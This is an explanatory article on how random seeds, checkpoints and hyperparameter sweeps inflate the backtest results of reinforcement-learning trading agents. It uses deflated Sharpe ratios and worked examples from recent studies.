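# Random seeds, checkpoints and hyperparameter sweeps as uncounted trials in reinforcement-learning trading backtests

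## What counts as a trial when a trading agent is trained?

A reinforcement-learning trading agent is a computer program that learns a rule for buying and selling by practising on past market prices. Researchers usually train dozens or hundreds of versions, which differ in their settings or only in the random numbers used in training, then score each version on historical data and publish the best. Part of the winning score is luck, and that part grows with the number of versions compared. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) argued that nobody can assess the risk that a trading strategy merely fits chance patterns in one stretch of data without knowing how many alternatives the researcher tried, and that researchers almost never report this number.

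Trials are harder to count for learning agents because a single training run can produce dozens of candidates, even if nobody meant to create them. Most of the direct evidence comes from small studies from 2025 and 2026, several of them preprints or student work.

### Backtests, Sharpe ratios and data windows

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed over a past period. It steps through historical prices, applies the strategy's trades and records the profit or loss at each step. Researchers usually summarize the resulting returns with a Sharpe ratio, which is the mean excess return (the return above that of a risk-free asset such as a government note) divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Multiplying the ratio by the square root of the number of return periods in a year annualizes it. For example, a strategy with a mean daily excess return of 0.05% and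 a daily standard deviation of 1% has a daily ratio of 0.05. With 252 trading days in a year, its annual ratio is 0.05 × √252, or about 0.79.

A backtest's Sharpe ratio is only an estimate of the strategy's true ratio, and a poor one over short periods. If the true ratio is zero and returns are independent and normally distributed, the annualised estimate has a standard deviation of about 1/√y, where y is the length of the backtest in years. So in a one-year backtest, roughly one in six strategies with a true ratio of zero will show a Sharpe ratio above 1.

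Researchers split the price history into three consecutive windows. They train the agent on the training window, choose among candidates on the validation window, and keep the test window for the final evaluation. Older finance writing has only two terms, in-sample for data used to design a strategy and out-of-sample for data that was not. By that definition the validation window is in-sample, even though the agent never trained on it, because choosing a candidate is part of the design.

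### Where the candidates come from

The typical set-up has four parts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes them for a portfolio of ten coins. The state is what the agent observes at each step: cash, holdings, prices and a few technical indicators. The action is a purchase, a sale or no trade. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, here the change in the portfolio's value less trading fees. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, represented in deep reinforcement learning by a neural network. Training replays the historical prices many times. Each replay is an episode, and the learning algorithm keeps adjusting the network to increase the reward the policy collects.

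Before the first episode, researchers choose an algorithm, the inputs, the size of the network and the learning rate (how far each update moves the network). Settings like these, which training does not learn, are called hyperparameters. If the reward combines several aims, such as profit minus penalties for drawdowns (falls from a previous peak) and for trading costs, researchers must also choose the reward weights, the coefficients that set how much each part counts. A configuration is one complete set of these choices.

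A trained agent depends on the random seed as well as the configuration. Training uses random numbers to set the initial network weights and to explore, which means deliberately trying actions that the current policy would not take. Some designs also choose each episode's starting day at random. The seed fixes these random choices, so two trainings with the same configuration and different seeds can produce different policies with different backtests. A run is one complete training with one configuration and one seed.

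Each training run yields more than one policy because the network keeps changing. Researchers commonly save copies of the network during the run, called checkpoints, score each on the validation window and keep the best. The sweep is the whole set of runs trained in the search for a good agent.

### A trial is a candidate that could have won

*Trial* has several meanings in the literature. Bailey and colleagues use it for a model configuration. Gort and colleagues use it for one set of hyperparameters, trained and scored over several splits of the data. Tuning software often uses it for a single run. Defining a trial by selection avoids the ambiguity: a candidate is a trial on a given stretch of data if its score there could have led to its selection. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of trading agents built on language models, gives the same definition: "What the researcher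 may select defines a trial."

In the review's example, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and five complete reruns of each make 60 trajectories. A researcher who picks the configuration with the best average over its five reruns chooses among 12 candidates, and the reruns serve as repeat measurements. If the researcher may instead keep the best single rerun, there are more candidates, up to all 60, even though the amount of computation is the same.

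Under this rule, losing runs count as much as winning ones, including runs that the researcher abandoned and versions revised after a look at the returns. Published studies count trials in different ways. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) multiplies 2,916 configurations by five seeds and corrects its Sharpe ratios for 14,580 trials. None of its performance margins survive the correction. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of automated strategy discovery, the software records every distinct strategy evaluation in the search. The record leaves out a few demonstration strategies that the researchers planted, because their extreme Sharpe ratios would have distorted the correction. The selection rule also excludes these strategies, provided that nobody would have presented one as a discovery.

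A trial also counts only for the window on which it was scored. A candidate's validation score combines its skill with its luck in that period. Choosing the highest score tends to select lucky candidates, so the winner's validation score overstates its skill, and the luck threshold (the ratio expected from the best of N unskilled trials) rises with N. The winner may have good or bad luck in the test window, but it wasn't chosen for that luck, so its test score is free of this inflation as long as that score played no part in any choice.

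Gort and colleagues suspect that many researchers go back and forth between training and testing periods. Someone who sees a disappointing test result, changes a reward weight, retrains and reports the second result has run two trials on the test window, whatever that window is called. Bailey and colleagues point out that holding data back does not solve this by itself, because the method does not account for how many attempts came before.

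### Counting one published pipeline

The FinMMEval Lab, a 2026 evaluation contest for financial AI systems, included a task in which entrants decide each day whether to buy, hold or sell Bitcoin and Tesla shares. *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (Neagu, Khan and Kosseim, 2026) describes an entry from Concordia University in enough detail to count most of its trials. The team compared four standard algorithms. PG (policy gradient) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjust the policy directly, DQL (deep Q-learning) learns to estimate the value of each action, and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) does both. Four algorithms and two assets make eight algorithm-asset pairs. The training window ended in December 2022, the validation window ran from January 2023 to the start of August 2024, and the test window ran from August 2025 to 12 April 2026.

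For each pair, the team drew 180 configurations at random, varying the learning rate, the network's width and depth, and other settings, and trained each configuration once. Every run used the same reward, the portfolio's growth in excess of growth in the asset's price. With eight pairs, the sweep comprised 8 × 180 = 1,440 runs.

Each run lasted up to 2,000 episodes, with a validation check every 50, so it produced at most 40 scored checkpoints. The sweep's 1,440 runs could therefore have produced at most 1,440 × 40 = 57,600 scored policies. The true figure is lower because a run stopped after ten consecutive checks without improvement. A run that peaked at its first check would have stopped after 11, so the minimum is 1,440 × 11 = 15,840. Neagu and colleagues do not give the actual total.

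For each pair, they retrained the configuration with the best validation performance from scratch and kept the new run's checkpoint with the highest validation Sharpe ratio, instead of deploying the winning policy from the sweep. That adds eight runs and at most 320 checkpoints. If the new run used a new seed (they do not mention seeds), retraining removes some of the luck in the first result. It does not remove whatever made the configuration suit that particular validation window, and choosing the best new checkpoint reintroduces some luck.

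| Choice in the CLaC pipeline | Candidates | Window that decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration, for one algorithm on one asset | 180 runs, at most 7,200 checkpoints | Validation |
| Checkpoint of the retrained run | At most 40 | Validation |
| Algorithm for the live contest | 4 per asset | Validation |
| Algorithm presented as the best performer | 4 per asset | Test |

The full search scored 57,600 checkpoints, but each asset's result was selected from at most half of them, since a Bitcoin run could not have produced the Tesla agent. That leaves 720 runs and 28,800 checkpoints per asset. Many of these checkpoints are nearly identical to neighbouring ones from the same run, so choosing the best of them inflates the result less than choosing the best of 28,800 independent agents would.

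All these candidates competed on the validation window, and it is the validation scores that the competition inflates. The drop from validation to test looks like a direct measure of the damage:

| Annualised Sharpe ratio | Tesla, validation | Tesla, test | Bitcoin, validation | Bitcoin, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 1.24 | 0.61 | 1.95 | −0.87 |
| PG | 1.21 | 0.55 | 1.43 | −0.33 |
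| PPO | 1.75 | 0.24 | 1.58 | −0.85 |
| DQL | 3.29 | 1.38 | 2.11 | −0.55 |
| DDPG | 2.03 | 1.44 | 1.87 | 0.23 |

The gap between validation and test scores is a poor measure of selection luck, though, because the market changed as well. Bitcoin nearly quadrupled over the validation window and lost a third of its value over the test window. The Sharpe ratio of simply holding it, which involves no selection, fell by 2.82 points between the two, and all four agents' ratios fell by less. Neagu and colleagues attribute the gap to the shift from a rising to a falling market, which seems right for Bitcoin. Luck is a more likely factor for Tesla, where DQL's lead over buy and hold shrank from 2.05 points to 0.77. DQL's validation score there was the highest in the table, so one would expect luck to have inflated it most. A single case is not enough to separate the effect of luck from that of the market.

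The test scores are less affected by selection. The team reports that it did not use the test window to select any run, checkpoint or configuration. It chose DQL for the live contest because DQL had the highest validation ratio on both assets, and kept it after DDPG did better on the test, reasoning that switching would itself be selection bias. DQL's test ratios of 1.38 and −0.55 are therefore not inflated by selection among the 1,440 runs. DDPG's ratios are somewhat inflated, because the abstract presents DDPG as the best performer on both assets, a choice made among only four candidates but based on the test window itself.

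This verdict depends on the team's own account, as it does for nearly every backtest. The test data were historical and available to entrants during development. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (Rashid, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which describes another entry, reports an offline backtest on the same public dataset. If the Concordia team had adjusted the reward or the inputs after seeing test results, each discarded version would count as a further trial on the test window. Nothing in the Concordia paper suggests that they did. Only the live contest, which began on 11 May 2026, used prices that no entrant could have seen while building an agent.

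A test score that is free of selection can still mislead. The team charged a trading cost of 0.2% during training but none during evaluation, to match the contest's rules, so the test returns are higher than a real account would have earned. The test window is also short. Over eight and a half months, the 1/√y rule gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 for the Sharpe ratio of an agent with no skill, so DQL's 1.38 on Tesla is only a little more than one standard deviation above zero. Rashid and colleagues included a baseline that chose its actions at random. On Bitcoin, over nearly the same months, its Sharpe ratio was 1.85, higher than that of any of the four trained agents on either asset.

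## How good does the best of many unskilled agents look?

A score like the random agent's 1.85 on Bitcoin is unsurprising when researchers train a hundred agents and keep the best. They can use probability theory to calculate the average top score when none of the agents has any skill.

### The expected maximum

If the scores of N unskilled agents are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation one, the average score stays near zero as N grows. The highest score tends to rise, because each new draw is another chance of a very high score.

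The chance that a score exceeds a high level x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so about N·e^(−x²/2) of the N scores lie above x. The highest score should be near the level that only one score exceeds. Setting N·e^(−x²/2) = 1 gives x = √(2 ln N).

The estimate √(2 ln N) is a little too high, because the true tail of the normal curve is thinner than e^(−x²/2), but it is a strict upper bound. Let M be the highest score and t any positive number. The exponential curve bends upwards, so e^(t·E[M]) is at most E[e^(tM)]. The largest of N positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, so E[e^(tM)] is at most N·e^(t²/2), where e^(t²/2) is the average of e^(tX) for a single score X. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). The proof does not assume independence, so the bound also holds for correlated agents.

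Bailey and colleagues give a closer approximation, written here as K(N):

K(N) = (1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so 1% of scores exceed Φ⁻¹(0.99). The constant e is 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, 0.5772. The formula comes from extreme-value theory, which shows that the highest of many normal scores approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve whose mean lies γ scale units above its peak. For N = 100, the peak is at Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, and the scale unit is Φ⁻¹(0.9963) − Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.68 − 2.33 = 0.35. The expected maximum is 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35, or about 2.53.

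| Unskilled agents, N | Upper bound √(2 ln N) | K(N) | Exact expected maximum | Best annual Sharpe ratio over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.53 | 2.51 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.26 | 3.24 | 1.46 |

The approximation is about 2.5% too high at five agents and less than 0.5% too high at a thousand. A blog post titled *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* checked it by simulating 10,000 batches of 100 strategies with no skill, and the best strategy in each batch scored 2.50 on average.

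The first few trials add the most inflation. Ten trials raise the expected maximum from zero to 1.57, and doubling that takes about 700 trials. An error in a large count therefore has a limited effect. In the Concordia team's pipeline, counting all 28,800 checkpoints per asset as independent trials, instead of the 720 runs, would raise K from 3.16 to 4.11.

### The luck threshold

Real Sharpe ratios do not have a standard deviation of one, so K(N) has to be scaled. The luck threshold is

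SR0 = √V · K(N)

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. If the agents are unskilled and independent, only estimation error separates their scores, and √V is about 1/√y for annual ratios measured over y years. Five years of daily data give 1/√5, or 0.45, and the best of 100 unskilled agents then shows about 0.45 × 2.53 = 1.13. That is the last column of the table.

Bailey and colleagues use the same relation to calculate how long a backtest must be to keep the expected best ratio of N unskilled strategies from exceeding 1. The required length is K(N)² years, which is about two years for seven trials and five for 45. A thousand trials would need 10.6 years, longer than many cryptocurrencies have existed. Design choices quickly increase the number of trials. Seven yes-or-no decisions make 128 configurations, and if none has skill, the best is still expected to show a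 ratio above 2.6 over one year.

A fixed pass mark fails for the same reason. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) describes an automated factor-investing system that accepts any candidate with a t-statistic of at least 3.0, or three standard errors above zero. K(N) reaches 3.0 at about 420 independent trials, so a longer search should find a skill-free candidate that passes. According to the paper, none of the earlier search systems it reviews bases its pass mark on the number of trials it runs.

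Researchers can measure V directly if they have kept every trial's returns. If their records are less uniform, they have to derive V from theory. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 trials but scored most of them by prediction accuracy or training loss instead of a Sharpe ratio, so it used the theoretical variance. With only 139 test days, the luck threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.2 per year at 252 trading days, and none of the study's portfolios came close to it.

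### From the threshold to the deflated Sharpe ratio

A winner just above the luck threshold could still owe its margin to estimation error. The probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR) allows for this. For any benchmark ratio SR*, it is

PSR(SR*) = Φ( (SR − SR*)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃·SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)·SR²) )

SR is the observed Sharpe ratio, and T is the number of returns used to calculate it. Φ converts its argument, a number of standard errors, into a confidence between 0 and 1. The skewness γ₃ measures the asymmetry of the returns, and is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis γ₄ measures how heavy the tails are, and is 3 for a normal distribution. Neither is related to the constant γ. With normal returns, the expression under the lower root reduces to 1 + SR²/2. Negative skewness and heavy tails make it larger, so the estimate is less certain and the confidence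 is lower.

The PSR is calculated as if the strategy were the only one tried. Bailey and colleagues generated a random walk of 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, and searched 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction for the best monthly trading rule. The winner had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and its PSR against zero was above 99%, although the prices contained nothing to predict. The best of 8,800 independent rules should have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.92 over that period. The winner probably fell short of this because many of the rules hold the same positions on the same days.

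Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for both selection among many trials and non-normal returns. Their deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is the PSR with the luck threshold as its benchmark:

DSR = PSR(SR0)

Every ratio in the formula must be per period. If T is the number of days, SR and SR0 must be daily ratios, so annual ratios are divided by √252, and V must be the variance of daily ratios. The blog post uses the example of a strategy with an annual ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, chosen from 100 trials whose annual ratios have a variance of 0.5. Its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The threshold is √0.5 × 2.53 = 1.79 per year, or 0.113 per day. The strategy's observed ratio is 0.157 per day. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

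| Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Only one trial, compared with zero | above 0.999 |
| Best of 100, if returns were normal | 0.94 |
| Best of 100, with the actual skewness and kurtosis (the DSR) | 0.90 |
| The same, with annual ratios entered by mistake | above 0.999 |

The DSR of 0.90 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was exactly 1.79, the benchmark here, would have scored below 2.5 in about 90% of such backtests. The blog post takes it to mean a 90% chance that the strategy's true ratio is positive. That reading uses zero as the benchmark and treats the DSR as a probability about the strategy, which strictly it is not. A DSR below 0.5 means that the winner fell short of the luck threshold. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) gives an example from pairs trading, which bets on the gap between two related share prices, here PepsiCo and Coca-Cola. The best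 of 901 trading policies had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a DSR of 0.423.

Published DSR values are worth recalculating. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.63 on Chinese shares over about 756 days, after trying roughly 50 configurations. It gives a luck threshold of 0.93 and a DSR of 0.978. But putting the paper's own figures into the DSR formula, including its skewness of −0.31 and excess kurtosis of 4.7, gives about 0.88, which is below the customary cutoff of 0.95.

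### When every agent rides the same market

The threshold formula assumes that unskilled scores are independent, roughly normal and centred on zero. Agents from one sweep are rarely independent, and a later section explains how to count them. For agents that can only buy or hold cash, assuming that scores centre on zero can cause a larger error than assuming independence.

Suppose the market had a Sharpe ratio of 0.8 over five years, and 100 unskilled long-only agents have ratios scattered around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best agent should have a ratio of about 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.53 = 1.31. The formula assumes a centre of zero, so it puts the luck threshold at 0.2 × 2.53 = 0.51. The winner's DSR is then 0.96, and an unskilled agent passes the test. Even the average agent, at 0.8, beats the threshold. The shared market raises every score and also keeps the scores close together,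 which makes V small and lowers the threshold.

In the Concordia team's Bitcoin results, all four selected agents had validation ratios that look high compared with zero, but only DQL did better than buying and holding.

The fix is to subtract the benchmark's return from the agent's return in each period and to compute every Sharpe ratio, V and the DSR from these differences. An agent that just follows the market then scores about zero. The benchmark should have the same market exposure as the agent. For example, an agent that always keeps half its money in cash has no skill, but it trails a fully invested benchmark when the market rises and beats it when the market falls. Subtracting only half the market's return removes this effect.

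*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) points out that the formula's error term allows for skewness and kurtosis but not for serial correlation. If good days tend to follow good days, T returns carry less information than T independent ones, and the DSR comes out too high. Extreme scores make the DSR too low for every other agent, because they enlarge V and so raise the threshold.

### What the DSR cannot tell

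Requiring a DSR of 0.95 is stricter than testing at the 5% significance level. With 100 trials over five years, a DSR of 0.95 requires an observed Sharpe ratio of about 1.87, which is the threshold of 1.13 plus 1.645 standard errors. The best of 100 independent unskilled agents reaches that ratio in only about one sweep in 700. A ratio of 1.47 is enough to reject the hypothesis that all the agents are unskilled, with a 5% risk of error. A researcher who discards every winner with a DSR below 0.95 will therefore lose some agents with real skill.

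Measuring V from the trials makes the DSR even stricter when the agents differ in skill, because V then includes real differences as well as noise. Suppose 100 agents have five-year ratios with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the winner scores 1.6. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.45, so nearly half the variance reflects skill. The measured V still gives a threshold of 1.52 and a DSR of only 0.57.

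Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, asks a different question: what is the best estimate of the winner's true ratio? Subtracting the expected maximum is one answer. In the example, it leaves 1.6 − 1.13 = 0.47. James–Stein shrinkage pulls the winner's score towards the average of all the scores instead, by an amount that depends on how much of their spread noise can explain. The estimate is

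mean + s·(winner − mean), where s = 1 − (N − 2)·(1/y) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

and s is set to zero if it comes out negative. Here s is 0.45 and the estimate is about 0.78. If all the agents were equally good, the scores would be no more spread out than noise makes them, s would be close to zero, and the estimate would fall to the average.

Pav compared these and other estimators on simulated searches of 10, 100 and 1,000 strategies with two to eight years of data. When true ratios followed a normal distribution, James–Stein shrinkage had the smallest errors and almost no bias, while subtracting the expected maximum took off too much. When the strategies fell into two groups, one good and one bad, subtracting the expected maximum did somewhat better. Pav warns that the simulated cases may not resemble real searches, but the results favour shrinkage for a sweep in which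 some configurations are plainly better than others. Shrinkage, like a measured V, requires the scores of all the losing configurations.

No correction for luck detects an error that every backtest shares. *What survives honest evaluation?* tested this by planting a strategy that could see future prices. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and easily passed the DSR. Backtesting software can also introduce errors. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) notes that a strategy can pass every multiple-testing correction and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio in another engine.

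### A gain of 103 standard deviations

*MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims a gain far larger than the number of trials could explain. Its system uses language models to rewrite the code of a Bitcoin trading program and does not train reinforcement-learning agents. A simulator scores each version on prices from 2024, and the language models then rewrite the best ones again. The test window runs from January to 10 October 2025. The most ambitious search evaluated 743 programs.

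| | Original, validation | Evolved, validation | Original, test | Evolved, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit after market impact | $83,000 | $1,855,000 | $47,000 | $724,000 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 4.81 | 8.85 | 3.82 | 5.65 |
| Traded volume | $0.5 billion | $7.3 billion | $0.24 billion | $3.6 billion |

To test for luck, the team imagined a search that draws each program's profit at random from a normal distribution centered on the original program's profit. They set the standard deviation to that profit divided by its Sharpe ratio, $82,600 / 4.81, or about $17,200. The best of 335 such draws should earn no more than $82,600 + $17,200 × √(2 ln 335), or about $141,000. The evolved program's profit was 103 standard deviations above the original's on validation and 45 above on the test. The team calls its arguments against luck "conclusive".

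Dollars are the wrong unit for this comparison, because a program can earn more simply by trading more. Another of the team's searches changed only how the program sets its target position and raised validation profit to $533,000, which is 26 standard deviations above the original by the same measure. The validation Sharpe ratio rose only from 4.81 to 4.83, so most of that gain came from larger trades. On the test window, the ratio rose from 3.82 to 4.45, and the team regards that improvement as genuine.

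To account for trade size, Kvasiuk and colleagues used their model of market impact (the cost of moving the price by trading) to estimate what the original program would have earned at the evolved program's volume. Applying that model to their published figures gives roughly $545,000 on validation and $380,000 on the test. The evolved program earned more than this on both, so size does not explain the whole gain. But resizing the original program, without improving its trading rule, would raise its validation result by about 27 standard deviations.

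Sharpe ratios allow a fairer test because they do not change when every position grows by the same factor. Over one year, each ratio has a standard error of about 1. Any of the 743 evaluated programs could have come out best, and K(743) is 3.17. If every program were really as good as the original, and their luck were independent, the highest ratio should be about 4.81 + 3.17 = 8.0. The evolved program's ratio was 8.85, which a search of this kind would reach by luck perhaps 2% to 5% of the time. That is fair evidence of a real improvement, but much weaker than 103 standard deviations would be.

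The calculation could err in either direction. The programs descend from one another, so their results are correlated, and luck should raise the best of them less than it would raise the best of 743 independent programs. That strengthens the case for the evolved program. But 4.81 is an estimate of the original program's ratio, and if the true value were one standard error higher, the best ratio expected from luck alone would be about 9.0.

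The Sharpe ratio rose by 1.83 in the test window, which was not used to select among the 743. Over 283 days each ratio has a standard error of about 1.15, so the difference between two independent ratios would have a standard error of about 1.6. The real error should be smaller because the two programs trade the same coin on related signals, and a paired comparison of their daily returns would show by how much. The other three searches that aimed at profit also improved on the test, by between 0.6 and 1.3 points, but they used the same prices and starting program, so they do not confirm the result independently. The team limited the number of adjustable parameters after pilot runs had failed "to generalize out-of-sample", so the test window influenced the design if those failures were on the 2025 prices.

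Selection luck is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement, but it is also only a small part of the reason to doubt these results. The original program, which forecasts prices from three moving averages of recent returns, already had a Sharpe ratio of 3.82 on the test. Kvasiuk and colleagues attribute their unusually accurate forecasts to the data, which merge prices from several exchanges and contain patterns that no single exchange has. The simulator also fills every order completely at its limit price once the market moves past that price. Both flaws raise the scores of all the programs in both windows, so counting the trials correctly or using an untouched test window would not remove them. Kvasiuk and colleagues say that the results do not carry over directly to live trading.

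## How much do results change with the random seed alone?

The effect of the random seed varies widely between published experiments. In a 2026 experiment with five seeds, the best run gained 133% over a 20-month test and the worst lost 11%. Other experiments found much smaller differences. The luck threshold rises in proportion to the spread between seeds.

### Why identical settings produce different traders

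One agent may start out favouring Apple and another Nvidia because their initial weights differ. The seed determines these weights, the exploratory trades and the order in which the algorithm learns from the results. PPO, for example, collects a stretch of trading days, shuffles them and updates the network on small groups of them.

Training is slow to correct these accidents because a good trade's advantage over a bad one is tiny compared with the noise in markets. Suppose one stock's expected return is 10 percentage points a year higher than another's, or 0.04 points a day, and each has a daily standard deviation of 2%. An agent holds one stock on a random half of 256 days and the other on the rest, and learns from their average daily returns on those days. The choice of days alone typically moves the gap between the two averages by about 0.2 percentage points, five times the real advantage.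 Two seeds that replay exactly the same prices can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which stock is better.

Further training tends to entrench the differences between seeds. An agent that favours one stock mostly explores portfolios close to its current one, so it learns more about that stock and less about the others. Replaying the same historical data adds no information, because the chance patterns in it don't change. A bad run also may not look bad during training. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these algorithms are sensitive to initialisation and can settle on inferior policies "without diagnostic indication".

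### Five seeds on five stocks

Concern about the effect of random seeds began outside finance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed that the choice of seeds and small implementation details can strongly affect benchmark results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) argued that researchers who compare algorithms over a handful of runs should report how uncertain the averages are.

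Djomo Goimba (2026), in *Seed Sensitivity and Risk Efficiency in PPO-Based Portfolio Allocation*, applied the same check to trading. The preprint introduces RiskLens Trader, a set of tools for examining trading agents' behavior. Its PPO agent divides its money each day among Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet, and cannot hold cash or bet on falling prices. The agent observes five price indicators per stock, its current holdings and the portfolio's value. Its reward is the day's return minus a trading cost of 0.1%.

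Training used 1,646 days up to July 2024, which the agent replayed about 18 times. The test covered the next 412 trading days, up to March 2026. Djomo Goimba trained one fixed configuration with five seeds and compared the results with four simple strategies:

| Strategy | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, seed 42 | 10.1% | 0.34 | −29.4% |
| PPO, seed 123 | 74.3% | 1.29 | −31.0% |
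| PPO, seed 456 | 132.6% | 1.78 | −29.0% |
| PPO, seed 789 | 35.5% | 0.69 | −32.5% |
| PPO, seed 999 | −11.4% | −0.16 | −28.6% |
| PPO, average | 48.2% | 0.79 | −30.1% |
| Equal weights, rebalanced daily | 33.6% | 0.83 | −26.5% |
| Buy and hold | 36.1% | 0.81 | −26.5% |
| Momentum (more in recent winners) | 41.5% | 0.94 | −24.8% |
| Minimum variance | 52.3% | 0.91 | −19.3% |

Seed 456 had nearly twice the Sharpe ratio of the best simple strategy, so a paper that reported only that seed would have looked convincing. The average across all five seeds is lower than the Sharpe ratio of any of the four simple strategies. But five seeds are too few to show that PPO is worse, because a standard 95% confidence interval for the average, based on the spread among the seeds, runs from −0.16 to 1.74.

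The reported return for the minimum-variance portfolio is probably wrong. Djomo Goimba reports that this portfolio never put more than 20.2% into one stock, so it was almost identical to equal weighting and could hardly have earned 52% when equal weighting earned 34%. Its Sharpe ratio and its volatility of 22.1% also imply a return of about 20% a year, not the reported 27.8%. The comparison of Sharpe ratios does not depend on the reported return.

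The agents' trading explains how their results could differ so much. The PPO agent replaced an average of 30% of its portfolio every day, compared with 0.5% for equal weighting. At the study's trading cost, that turnover costs about 7.7% of the portfolio a year. The agent's portfolio was also concentrated. The sum of its squared portfolio weights averaged 0.59, roughly equivalent to holding equal amounts of 1.7 stocks, and its largest position reached 96% of the portfolio. With so much money in one or two stocks at a time, much of the result depends on which ones the agent picks.

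Djomo Goimba also associates the favourable runs with high turnover and concentration. The published figures do not establish this, because they average both measures over all five seeds. They show that PPO traded more and diversified less than the simple strategies, but the run with seed 999 may have had similar turnover and concentration to the run with seed 456 and picked worse stocks.

### Deflating the best seed

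A researcher could have trained these five agents and published only seed 456. The preprint doesn't report a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR), but its figures are enough to calculate one if daily returns were roughly normal. If seed 456 had been the only run, the confidence that its true Sharpe ratio exceeds zero would be 98.8%. Counting all five runs raises the threshold from zero to 0.91, because the sample standard deviation of the five ratios is 0.766 and K(5) is 1.193. With this luck threshold, the DSR is 0.87, below the customary cutoff of 0.95.

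The preprint's own standard deviation is 0.69, because Djomo Goimba divides the sum of squared deviations by five, not four. Using 0.69 would give a DSR of 0.89. The choice of divisor would not matter with 100 runs, but most studies of seeds have fewer than ten. The assumption of normal returns probably matters too, because a portfolio with most of its money in one technology stock can have sudden large losses, which would reduce the confidence further.

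Even 0.87 is too favorable to the winner, because the threshold is calculated as if unskilled agents score about zero. These agents were always fully invested in five stocks that did well, and an equal-weight portfolio of those stocks had a ratio of 0.83. A fairer threshold starts from the seeds' average ratio of 0.79. Adding the 0.91 expected from luck gives 1.70, close to the observed 1.78.

| Benchmark for seed 456 | Benchmark ratio | Confidence that the true ratio is higher |
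|---|---|---|
| Zero, as if there had been one run | 0 | 98.8% |
| Luck threshold for five trials | 0.91 | 86.5% |
| Seed average plus expected luck | 1.70 | 54% |

The agreement between 1.70 and 1.78 is weaker evidence than it looks, because seed 456 is one of the five values used to calculate the average and the standard deviation. In any sample of five, the highest value must lie between 0.45 and 1.79 sample standard deviations above the mean. Seed 456 is 1.30 above, close to the 1.24 typical of five normal draws. This is what we would expect if the seeds differed only by luck, but it does not rule out real differences. Djomo Goimba evaluated only one test period. A second would help distinguish skill from luck, since a better agent should tend to lead again.

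### Large and small spreads

The same learning program can look very unstable in one paper and steady in another. AlphaGen uses PPO to write formulas that rank stocks by expected return, and a separate procedure turns the rankings into trades. In *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity*, Li, Liu and Liu (2026) compared it with Agora, their own system of language-model agents. They trained AlphaGen with three seeds on the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies. For each seed, they combined 30 formulas into one ranking, bought the top tenth of the stocks and sold short the bottom tenth, betting that their prices would fall.

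Over 91 trading days in early 2026, one seed had a Sharpe ratio of 1.33 and another had −3.06. The published average implies about −0.54 for the third. *AlphaSAGE* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also tested AlphaGen, using five seeds over three years on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. The standard deviation across seeds was only 0.13.

Two other studies trained agents to trade directly. Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, trained PPO agents with 21 seeds on 30 US stocks, using price indicators and a language model's ratings of news. They also trained seven agents with SAC (soft actor-critic), which stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, compared several agents that trade a fund tracking the S&P 500 index, with five seeds each. The PPO-HRAP agent combines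 PPO with a fixed trading rule.

The last two columns of the table are calculated. The sampling error comes from the 1/√y rule, and the expected gain is the standard deviation multiplied by K(5).

| Study and agent | Seeds | Test days | Mean Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation across seeds | Sampling error of one run | Expected gain from keeping the best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, AlphaGen | 3 | 91 | −0.76 | 2.21 | 1.66 | 2.63 |
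| Djomo Goimba, PPO | 5 | 412 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues, AlphaGen | 5 | about 730 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
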